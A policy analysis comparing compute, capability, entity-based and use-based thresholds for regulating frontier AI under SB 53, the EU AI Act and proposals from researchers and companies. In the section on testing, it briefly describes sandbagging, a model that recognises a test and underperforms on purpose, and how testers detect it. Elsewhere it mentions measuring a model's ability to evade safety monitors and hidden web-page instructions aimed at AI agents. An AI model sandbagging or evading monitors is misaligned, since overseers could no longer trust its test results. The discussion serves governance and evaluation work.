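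The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 without breaking the estimation rule. That is a wide margin for a threshold that people recommend for its precision. Heim and Koessler worried less about exact methods because the compute used in the final large training run was growing about fourfold a year, so most new models would soon be far above any threshold.

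### What to count

The formula covers one training run, but a finished model usually depends on many other computations. SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The Commission's guidelines generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and they list examples. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base enforcement on them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting nearly everything the developer spends on the project.

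| Use of compute | SB 53 | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless it only reduces risk |
| Generating unpublished training data | Not addressed | Counts | Counts |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Not addressed | Excluded | Counts, unless the teacher was already openly available |
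| Research that only teaches the staff something | Not addressed | Excluded | Grey area |
| Safety testing | Not addressed | Excluded | Excluded if it only reduces risk |

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, since the model's parameters aren't being updated. If a dense 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens, that adds 8 × 10^24 operations. The Commission also counts discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy researchers from Google DeepMind, puts synthetic data at about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for the model phi-4, but describes this as an extreme case.

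The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text. This seems to let a developer publish its own synthetic data and then train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could still count resources that the same developer released recently, for example within the six months before development began.

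Long training runs often go wrong. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes returning to an earlier saved state when training became unstable. The Commission doesn't count compute used on failed experiments whose only benefit is what people learned from them. It doesn't specifically address the part of a successful run that a developer undoes, but its general rule suggests leaving that out too, because those operations didn't shape the final parameters. Casper and colleagues object to leaving out discarded branches of development, since developers could use the exclusion to hide real work. Counting discarded work also makes inspection easier, because a cloud company's records show the total hours its chips ran but not which hours were wasted.

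**Reinforcement learning.** In this stage, a model attempts problems and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Heim and Koessler would leave it out and count only pre-training, the first large run, in which the model learns to predict text. They had three reasons:

- scaling laws describe pre-training;
- later training usually added only about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew, apart from one small robotics model;
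- developers fine-tune the same model many times, so repeated measurement would be a nuisance.

The second reason has become weaker over time. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Compute for this kind of training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. California and the Commission are right to count reinforcement learning as part of training compute.

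In the EU, the compute used to generate a model's own attempts during reinforcement learning probably counts toward the threshold, as compute for producing unpublished synthetic data. But the Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts, even though the quality of the scores strongly affects what the main model learns.

Developers sometimes average the parameters of several models to make a new one. The Commission adds up the compute behind all of them. Merging two separately trained models at 6 × 10^24 operations each would therefore produce a model at 1.2 × 10^25, above a threshold that neither had crossed. If both came from the same base model, it would make sense to count the base only once, but the Commission doesn't say so explicitly.

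The Commission considers a model to be the same model from the start of its main training run until the end of its life, however much its developer trains it after release. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and adds 3 × 10^23 every month. In the fourth month the total reaches 1.02 × 10^25, and the developer has to notify the Commission about a model that is already on sale. SB 53 also counts later modifications, including those made after release. Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer customers, which can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

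Counting later training toward a compute threshold could discourage developers near the threshold from doing extra safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt training that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can show that it doesn't also improve capabilities. The Commission excludes safety tests but counts any training that changes the model's parameters. Its rule is easier to enforce, because with an exemption developers could describe much useful fine-tuning as safety work.

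### When another company modifies the model

Many companies adapt models that someone else trained. If every adaptation made a company a regulated developer, the law would cover far more firms than anybody intended. The Commission therefore treats the company as the provider of a new model only when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Suppose training the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that fine-tunes it with 6 × 10^24 operations, or 20% of the original compute, stays below the one-third threshold. A company that uses 1.2 × 10^25, or 40%, exceeds the threshold and becomes the provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk. It must notify the Commission and meet the duties for such models, although its technical documentation only has to cover the modification. The Commission uses a fraction because training on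 a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger. It expects few companies to reach the threshold at present.

If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the test for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The first company used 6 × 10^24 operations, so it would be a provider under this test. Whether the same fine-tuning is covered can therefore depend on what the original developer chose to disclose.

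Other drafters have chosen different thresholds. SB 1047 would have used a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, together with its $10 million cost test. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that regulators count fine-tuning toward a compute threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement in performance, about 2%, when it used at least 14.4% of that compute. The Commission cites no comparable measurement for its one-third rule, which it adopted because it expects that much extra training to change a model significantly.

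SB 53 leaves a gap when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a company openly releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The resulting model, at 1.1 × 10^26, fits the definition of a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. Neither company meets that test, so on a natural reading nobody owes the duties. The EU has a similar problem at a tenth of the scale, because a company that adds 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 has used only 22% of the original compute, which is below the Commission's one-third threshold. The Commission has more room to respond, since that threshold is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model.

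### A model just under the European threshold

DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows how much can depend on these choices. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and it was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the European threshold. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26, more than three times the American threshold, but the chips never performed most of those operations. A drafter who copied the formula into a statute without limiting it to dense models would make this overcount.

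After pre-training, DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make more than ten specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single final model to imitate them. If each of ten specialists took 1% as much compute as pre-training, the typical figure Heim and Koessler gave for fine-tuning, and the final stage took another 1%, these stages would have added 11% to the compute used in pre-training.

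| Counting rule | What it includes | Total operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Pre-training | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |
| European Commission | Pre-training and the final stage | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Casper and colleagues | Everything above and the ten specialists | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |

The Commission's rule and the one from Casper and colleagues are both reasonable. A teacher can help train many students, and counting all of its compute toward each of them would exaggerate the total. But DeepSeek's specialists were a step in making this particular model, and leaving them out ignores much of the work that made it capable. Casper and colleagues had cited the Commission's draft guidelines in support of counting teachers, but the final version excludes them.

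If V4-Pro did cross the EU threshold, DeepSeek could still argue that it doesn't belong among the most advanced models, and could support this with its own estimate that V4 trails the frontier by three to six months. A developer whose model crosses California's 10^26 threshold can't make that argument, and SB 53 leaves open whether the compute used to train teacher models counts. A state that wants a hard threshold needs rules for counting compute that are at least as detailed as the European Commission's. It should also require developers to itemise what they included and left out, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

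## The case for drawing the line by capability

Whether DeepSeek's V4-Pro crosses the European compute threshold depends on the counting rule, but its capabilities are the same either way. Supporters of capability thresholds see this as a flaw in counting operations. They argue that someone planning a biological attack cares whether a model can help, regardless of the size of its training run.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that compute-based definitions can put two models with identical capabilities under different rules. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, define frontier models. CAISI would base the definition on the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk and update it regularly. Sexton accepts compute as a workable proxy for now but also wants officials to be able to designate individual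 models by capability. He would give that power to the federal government because developers sell the same model in every state.

The invented company Cedar used about 10^24 operations to distill a small model from a larger one. If the larger model could guide a novice through making a pathogen and Cedar's model inherited that ability, Cedar would still have no obligations under the three state laws. A capability threshold would cover both models. It would also exempt a company that used 3 × 10^26 operations on a training run but produced a mediocre model.

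But a definition based on capability can be relative or absolute. A relative definition covers the best models of the day, and an absolute one covers any model that can do a specified dangerous thing. Suppose that in 2026 the three best models are also the only ones that can help a novice make a pathogen. Both definitions cover those three. By 2028 a hundred cheap models may have the same ability, while the best three have moved far ahead. The relative definition would then cover three models and the absolute one over a hundred. The Center for Data Innovation wants a small category that also tracks danger, but it probably can't have both for long.

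### The European definition

Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" in relative terms, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, in the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, a model enters the stricter category if it has high-impact capabilities according to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets the first condition.

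Article 51 doesn't name a benchmark or a score. In the preamble, AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls the compute figure an initial threshold and asks the Commission to supplement it with benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks. The assessment may also consider how many users the model could affect, so the European test isn't purely one of capability. A fairly ordinary model might qualify for designation because it has a very large number of users.

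Developers can rebut the presumption by comparing their model with the best ones, which becomes easier as the best models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could have been among the best in 2024, but a developer that released an equally capable model in late 2026 could easily show that it was inferior to the leading models of that time. Rebuttal therefore corrects some of the over-inclusion that a fixed number causes, and designation can correct under-inclusion. However, the developer has to assemble the evidence for each model, and the Commission has to notice a capable model whose developer never notified it.

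V4-Pro would be a difficult case for designation. DeepSeek estimates that it trails the frontier by a few months, so on a literal reading it doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission could still call its capabilities equivalent, since the Act doesn't specify how small the gap has to be. Replacing a rule with a standard means a developer can't settle that question by calculation.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model that its developer uses only internally may fall outside the category, however capable it is.

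### Capability, risk and outcome thresholds

AI companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks, to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, compares these with the alternatives in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A capability threshold names something a model can do that would pose an unacceptable risk if the developer took no precautions. As a statutory clause, it might read:

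> A developer shall notify the state if a model, tested without safeguards, raises the share of novices who complete a simulated weapon-making task by at least 20 percentage points.

The forum describes such a test in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Novices attempt the core steps of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. Suppose 5 of 100 people succeed without the model and 30 of 100 with it. The measured increase is 25 percentage points, which crosses the threshold. But with groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 35 points, so even a well-run trial with 200 people leaves room to argue about whether the law applies.

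A risk threshold instead sets the probability of harm that society will tolerate:

> No developer may release a model that adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills over 50 people.

This comes closest to what the public cares about and gives the developer credit for safeguards that work, but it requires numbers that nobody has. Suppose two people a year attempt such an attack, the model raises each one's chance of completing the core steps by 25 points, and one in a hundred who complete them go on to kill over 50 people. The model adds 2 × 0.25 × 0.01, or 1 in 200 a year, which is fifty times the limit. If one person tries every fifty years, the same model with the same test result adds 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the limit. The forum notes that aviation regulators can set acceptable failure rates because they have long records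 and understand how aircraft fail, while AI regulators lack both the records and the understanding.

An outcome threshold starts from a list of disasters and the ways somebody might cause them:

> No developer may release a model that would uniquely enable any attack listed in Schedule A, including one that cuts off a city's electricity for a week.

The forum cites Meta's framework for this approach. The list of disasters should go out of date more slowly than a list of capabilities, which is useful in a statute. The word "uniquely" sensibly excludes help that people could already get from a textbook. But once one company has openly released a dangerous model, no later model with the same ability is unique, so the clause exempts them all.

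The forum considers capability thresholds a reasonable compromise, since they are closer to the danger than compute and easier to measure than risk. It warns that they can fail to account for how people will use a system. California's SB 53 already relies on them to some extent by requiring large developers to publish the thresholds in their frameworks. Each company writes its own thresholds, which determine what it does next. A test that determines whether the law applies at all has to meet a much higher standard, because a legislature can't replace an outdated test in a week, as a developer can.

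### What a test can establish

Unlike a compute threshold, a capability test can't trigger duties before training, because it needs a model to test. Forecasts could help with this. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods of predicting how well AI agents will perform. Some predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date, while the others first predict a general measure of ability and then derive the score from it. A developer could use a forecast as a signal to prepare for tests, but it makes a poor trigger for legal duties. If the forecast uses training compute, the rule is in effect a compute threshold again, and if it uses release date, it describes the industry trend more than any particular model.

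Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Better prompts, more tools or a little extra training can reveal abilities that a quick test misses, a difference evaluators call the elicitation gap. The *Autonomy evals guide* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, advises testers on how to allow for it. The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries the task once will probably record a failure. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. A clause covering models that "can" complete the task is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies the number of attempts.

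If a developer avoids legal duties when its model fails a capability test, it has a reason to stop testing after the first attempt. An agency could set a minimum effort or send in outside testers, but then no one could reliably tell which developers the law covered until a competent testing body existed. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role intended for them in governance plans.

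Tests become too easy as models improve, a problem called **saturation**. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) follows MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there is almost no room left to improve. A legal threshold set at 85% in 2021 would have covered no models at first and every serious model a few years later.

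METR tried to avoid this by measuring how long a software task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a human programmer. It estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the result to something like 8 or 20 hours. If a law had set a threshold of 24 hours, neither the developer nor the regulator could have shown which side Opus 4.6 was on. Harder tasks would help, but timing one programmer on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 in pay.

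Saturation affects some legal tests more than others. Passing a saturated test still shows that a model has at least the capability tested, which is enough to bring it under a law. But a developer that wants to prove its model isn't dangerous needs a test the model fails, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post by a METR researcher, describes a shortage of such tests. Saturation affects the EU's relative definition less, because a developer only needs a benchmark that separates its model from the leading ones.

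A developer can train a model to fail particular questions, and a model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can look for this by briefly training the model on similar tasks. If the ability is already there, the score may jump. This requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers rarely have unless the law provides it. Companies have a commercial reason to score well on coding tests, which partly offsets the incentive to hide ability. They have no such reason on the most important tests, such as those for helping with biological weapons, because nobody advertises a high score on them.

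**Training for the test.** If the law specifies a public test, developers can train their models to score higher or lower on it, whichever benefits them. A company that lowers its model's biology score by removing weapons-related material from the training data may have made the model safer, which is what the legislator wanted. If it has only taught the model to fail the published questions, the danger remains. Keeping the questions secret makes that harder, but then developers can't work out in advance whether the law will apply to them, which California's yearly review must consider.

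### Loss and capability indices

Testing for a single dangerous ability is hard, so some people would use a general measure of how good a model is. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 that loss on its own would be a bad basis for a limit. Both were writing about agreements between companies, but a legislature that borrowed either idea would face the same difficulties.

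Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The tester shows it text it hasn't seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

> loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to each correct token)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. If it improves to 1/3, its loss falls to ln 3, about 1.10.

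A capability index starts from benchmark results for the finished model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks with a method from exam design called item response theory. It estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness *a* for each benchmark, so that the expected score is:

> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

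A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because hard and easy benchmarks share one scale, the index can keep rising after any one of them saturates. Anthropic uses its own version, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial set of notes on an Anthropic model card. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones.

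*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 135 and a steepness of 0.1, the index's formula gives them expected scores of about 38%, 45% and 62%. A regulator who looked only at loss would have seen three almost identical models. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

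Kaplan makes the same point with OpenAI's models. The last two columns of this table apply two invented limits to his figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Loss below 0.88? | Index above 145? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | No | No |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 (0.876) | 137 | Yes | No |

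A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Kaplan also objects that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training method in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). He argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of teaching models the wrong behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents of that kind.

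The pace of change makes a fixed loss limit riskier still. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit set 0.1 below the current level would last about four and a half years at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one. A single limit also couldn't apply to every company while each one measures loss on its own data.

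Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. A statute would have to say how the measurements combine. A law that applied when a model crossed *either* of the two limits in the table would cover o3 and GPT-4.5. Requiring *both* would exempt these models and let a developer escape the law by manipulating the easier measure. "Either" seems clearly better if the first consequence of crossing a limit is only closer examination.

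Kaplan's case against relying on loss is convincing, but an index score is still too imprecise to decide on its own who owes legal duties. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could say with confidence whether it exceeds 155. The range can widen for the best models, since few benchmarks are hard enough for them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the same unofficial notes, adds that different reasonable selections of benchmarks can favour or disfavour a model.

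### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy contains a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in November 2026 the company said it had met that threshold. It made the announcement in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares with earlier versions. On October 26 Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

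A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest model, had said the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The two documents are consistent because the policy offers two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and according to the system card, Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the usual pace, or two years' worth of improvement in one. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

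Each part of that test is hard to settle, even with good access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's public August report had put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR calculated that the private version implied 1.97.

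METR also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's progress more broadly. Its main estimate was that progress had sped up to 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The earlier figures may have understated Anthropic's progress, or its competitors may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

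The cause of the acceleration is as uncertain as its size. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If that is right, the pace could have doubled without meeting the policy's condition about AI.

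Suppose a legislator turned the policy's wording into a duty:

> A developer shall notify the state within 15 days of observing or expecting that AI will double its pace of progress.

Without "or expecting", this clause would apply too late, because benchmark trends describe research that has already happened. A regulator also couldn't prove that a developer had observed a doubling when the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. With "or expecting", the clause can apply in time, but it depends on the developer's own forecast. Two companies with the same data could owe different duties because one was more pessimistic, and the company that forecast honestly would be the one that had to report. It would also be hard to say when the 15 days began, since Anthropic could have formed the expectation on November 10, a week earlier, or in the summer.

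Outsiders can't check the forecast either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and Zinner reports that this included forecasts for future models. A better clause would require developers to record their forecasts at fixed intervals and show them to the regulator unredacted. It would apply when a doubling was reasonably foreseeable from those records, so a company couldn't avoid the duty by declining to form a view. Because this is a standard, a court might disagree with the developer about what was reasonably foreseeable.

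The clause would also have to apply the threshold to the company. Anthropic met its threshold without any model meeting it, so a law that attached duties only to covered models would not have applied.

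## The case for regulating companies or uses instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should attach duties to developers. They would use an entity-based trigger, a fact about the developer such as how much it spends on AI research each year. Under such a law, Anthropic would have duties if it met the threshold for research spending, even if its newest model fell below a threshold for models. Other critics of model thresholds would regulate uses of AI, such as screening tenants or refusing loans.

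### Why regulate the company

Facts about models go out of date quickly. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although OpenAI almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also list problems in counting compute. They expect states to solve these problems differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another.

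Frontier AI companies change more slowly than their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten such companies in the United States, and they think legislators without technical training can track the companies more easily than the models.

Much of the danger also depends on what a company does with its models. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each may be fairly safe alone, but if the developer lets the agent query the weaker model, the two could help with an attack that neither could support separately. A law that covers only the agent could miss this danger, because the developer could test the agent, find that it lacks the information and stop there.

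Other failures don't depend on a model's properties. A developer might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check meant to prevent such failures.

American law already regulates many banks and insurers mainly as companies, with requirements that vary with size, but it regulates drugs product by product. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the difference by what can go wrong after a sale. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a safe financial product can quickly become risky if the bank's controls fail. They think AI is more like banking, because developers keep running and changing their models after release while attackers look for new ways to exploit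 them, such as hiding instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. A model that resisted every known attack may need new defences a few months later.

The comparison with financial regulation supports continuous supervision of the company, but it gives weaker support for any particular test of which companies to supervise. A bank's size adds to the danger because a larger bank owes more money to more people when it fails. An AI laboratory's research budget is a much less direct guide to the harm it could do. Financial law also regulates some products, for instance through consumer protection rules, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that AI will need a mixture of approaches too.

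An entity-based trigger also avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in the systems it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to raise capabilities or risks substantially. The developer could then divide its systems into "models" however it liked. Someone would still have to judge what counts as major, but a regulator needs to make that judgment about risk anyway.

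### The sample clause

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample statutory language with a threshold of $1 billion. In shortened form, it would read:

> A covered frontier developer is a person or company that spent over $1 billion on covered AI research and development last calendar year, or plans to do so this year.

Because planned spending counts, the duties can begin before the company has spent the money. "Covered" research is work intended to produce models that can "perform a wide range of intellectual tasks", with adaptability or reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". The authors call the language illustrative and say that legislators could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

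The definition of covered research brings back some of the vagueness of a capability threshold. A company that spent $1.2 billion could argue that $300 million went on models for driving or protein design, which would put it under the $1 billion threshold. This argument probably wouldn't exempt the leading developers, which spend far more than that, but it could lead to disputes about the companies just behind them.

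The calendar-year rule also has a gap. If a developer spent $1.5 billion in 2026 and nothing afterwards, the rule would stop applying to it in 2028, even if 100 million people still used its model. Ball's own draft statute counts spending over the previous 36 months, so it would cover this developer until sometime in 2029. It would also cover a company that spends $400 million every year, which the calendar-year rule would never do.

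Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, so $1 billion would pay for about fourteen such runs. A developer could therefore train a frontier model, as the states define it, and stay well below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a high threshold because it exempts start-ups and lets a government with few technical experts concentrate on the largest developers. They expect legislators to adjust it, though less often than they would adjust a compute threshold.

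A law can also use a model to determine which companies it covers, then regulate each company as a whole. One example in the paper is a law covering any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations. The paper calls this design a sensible intermediate step. SB 53, which California passed two months after the paper was published, has roughly this form, because the safety framework it requires also covers a large developer's security and its internal use of models.

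### Revenue, research spending and compute spending

Revenue is the easiest of the three to check, because companies already calculate it for their accounts and tax returns, but most of it may have nothing to do with AI. Research spending is closer to the activity the law is about, but it leaves more room for creative accounting, since somebody has to decide which salaries, data purchases and chips count as research. Spending on compute is narrower and often easier to verify, at least when a developer rents its chips and receives an invoice. If the developer owns its data centres, the law would need a rule for pricing each hour of use.

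The table compares the triggers using four invented companies. The revenue threshold is the $500 million in the state laws, applied here without the laws' other conditions. The threshold for research spending is Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion. They suggest no figure for compute spending, so the table uses $500 million a year.

| Company | Revenue over $500 million | Research spending over $1 billion | Compute spending over $500 million |
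|---|---|---|---|
| A retailer with a weak customer-service model | Yes ($40 billion) | No ($50 million) | No ($10 million) |
| A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale | No ($0) | Yes ($3 billion) | Yes ($2 billion) |
| A small firm that distils a strong model | No ($5 million) | No ($4 million) | No ($1 million) |
| A group that splits equally into two affiliates | Only if the law adds them together ($900 million in total) | Only if the law adds them together ($1.6 billion in total) | Only if the law adds them together ($1 billion in total) |

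A revenue threshold alone would cover half the country's large companies, so the states combine it with a compute threshold. A trigger based on AI spending would leave out a large retailer that spends little on AI. But the sample clause would cover a retailer that spent $1.2 billion on general-purpose AI and produced only a weak model, a case Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss. Under a disclosure law, this mistake would do little harm, because the retailer would only have to publish a report containing little of interest. Audits or licences would burden it much more.

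A revenue trigger works badly for AI laboratories, which can spend investors' money for years before they sell anything and may keep their strongest models for their own research. New York's amended RAISE Act has this gap because it replaced the original test of compute spending with a revenue test. Triggers based on research spending or compute spending work much better for laboratories, and this is the best argument for preferring either to revenue.

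None of the three triggers covers a small firm that distils a strong model. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread to many cheap models, entity-based regulation "may not be an adequate approach" on its own, though they would keep it for the distinctive risks at the frontier. Another entity-based law could cover the smaller firms if there were few enough to manage, but they doubt that would last long. They argue that strict limits on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They have more confidence in spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models.

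They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. In a footnote, they consider a supplementary trigger for any developer whose system clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, but they would use it cautiously while experts still disagree about what counts as evidence of such capabilities.

A corporate group could try to avoid the thresholds by splitting into two affiliates. If each has $450 million in revenue and spends $800 million on research, including $500 million on compute, neither exceeds any threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. A court can disregard the legal separation between companies when their owners abuse it, labour law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer, and banking regulators look for common control. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that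 an attempt to evade the thresholds this way would be obvious.

That reply is partly convincing, but the sample clause refers only to "an individual or entity" and doesn't mention affiliates. Proving abuse in court is slow and uncertain. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue automatically, and a spending trigger could easily count their spending the same way.

### The case for regulating uses

An insurer, a novelist and a landlord can use the same language model, and only some of their uses can hurt anyone. Supporters of use-based regulation would leave the developer free to experiment and impose duties on the uses where harm occurs. A banking regulator already understands lending and a medical regulator understands diagnosis, and neither has to predict what the next model will be able to do.

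In many cases existing law is enough. A bank that refuses applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk, a formula or a language model made the decision, and nobody has to establish whether the tool was AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are also already illegal. This approach would also cover the small firm with the distilled model, and the retailer, once either used its model unlawfully.

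General law works less well when the victim can't see what happened. A rejected applicant may not know that a computer scored the application, let alone which facts lowered the score. This is a good reason to add duties for particular uses, such as telling people about the tool and letting them challenge the result.

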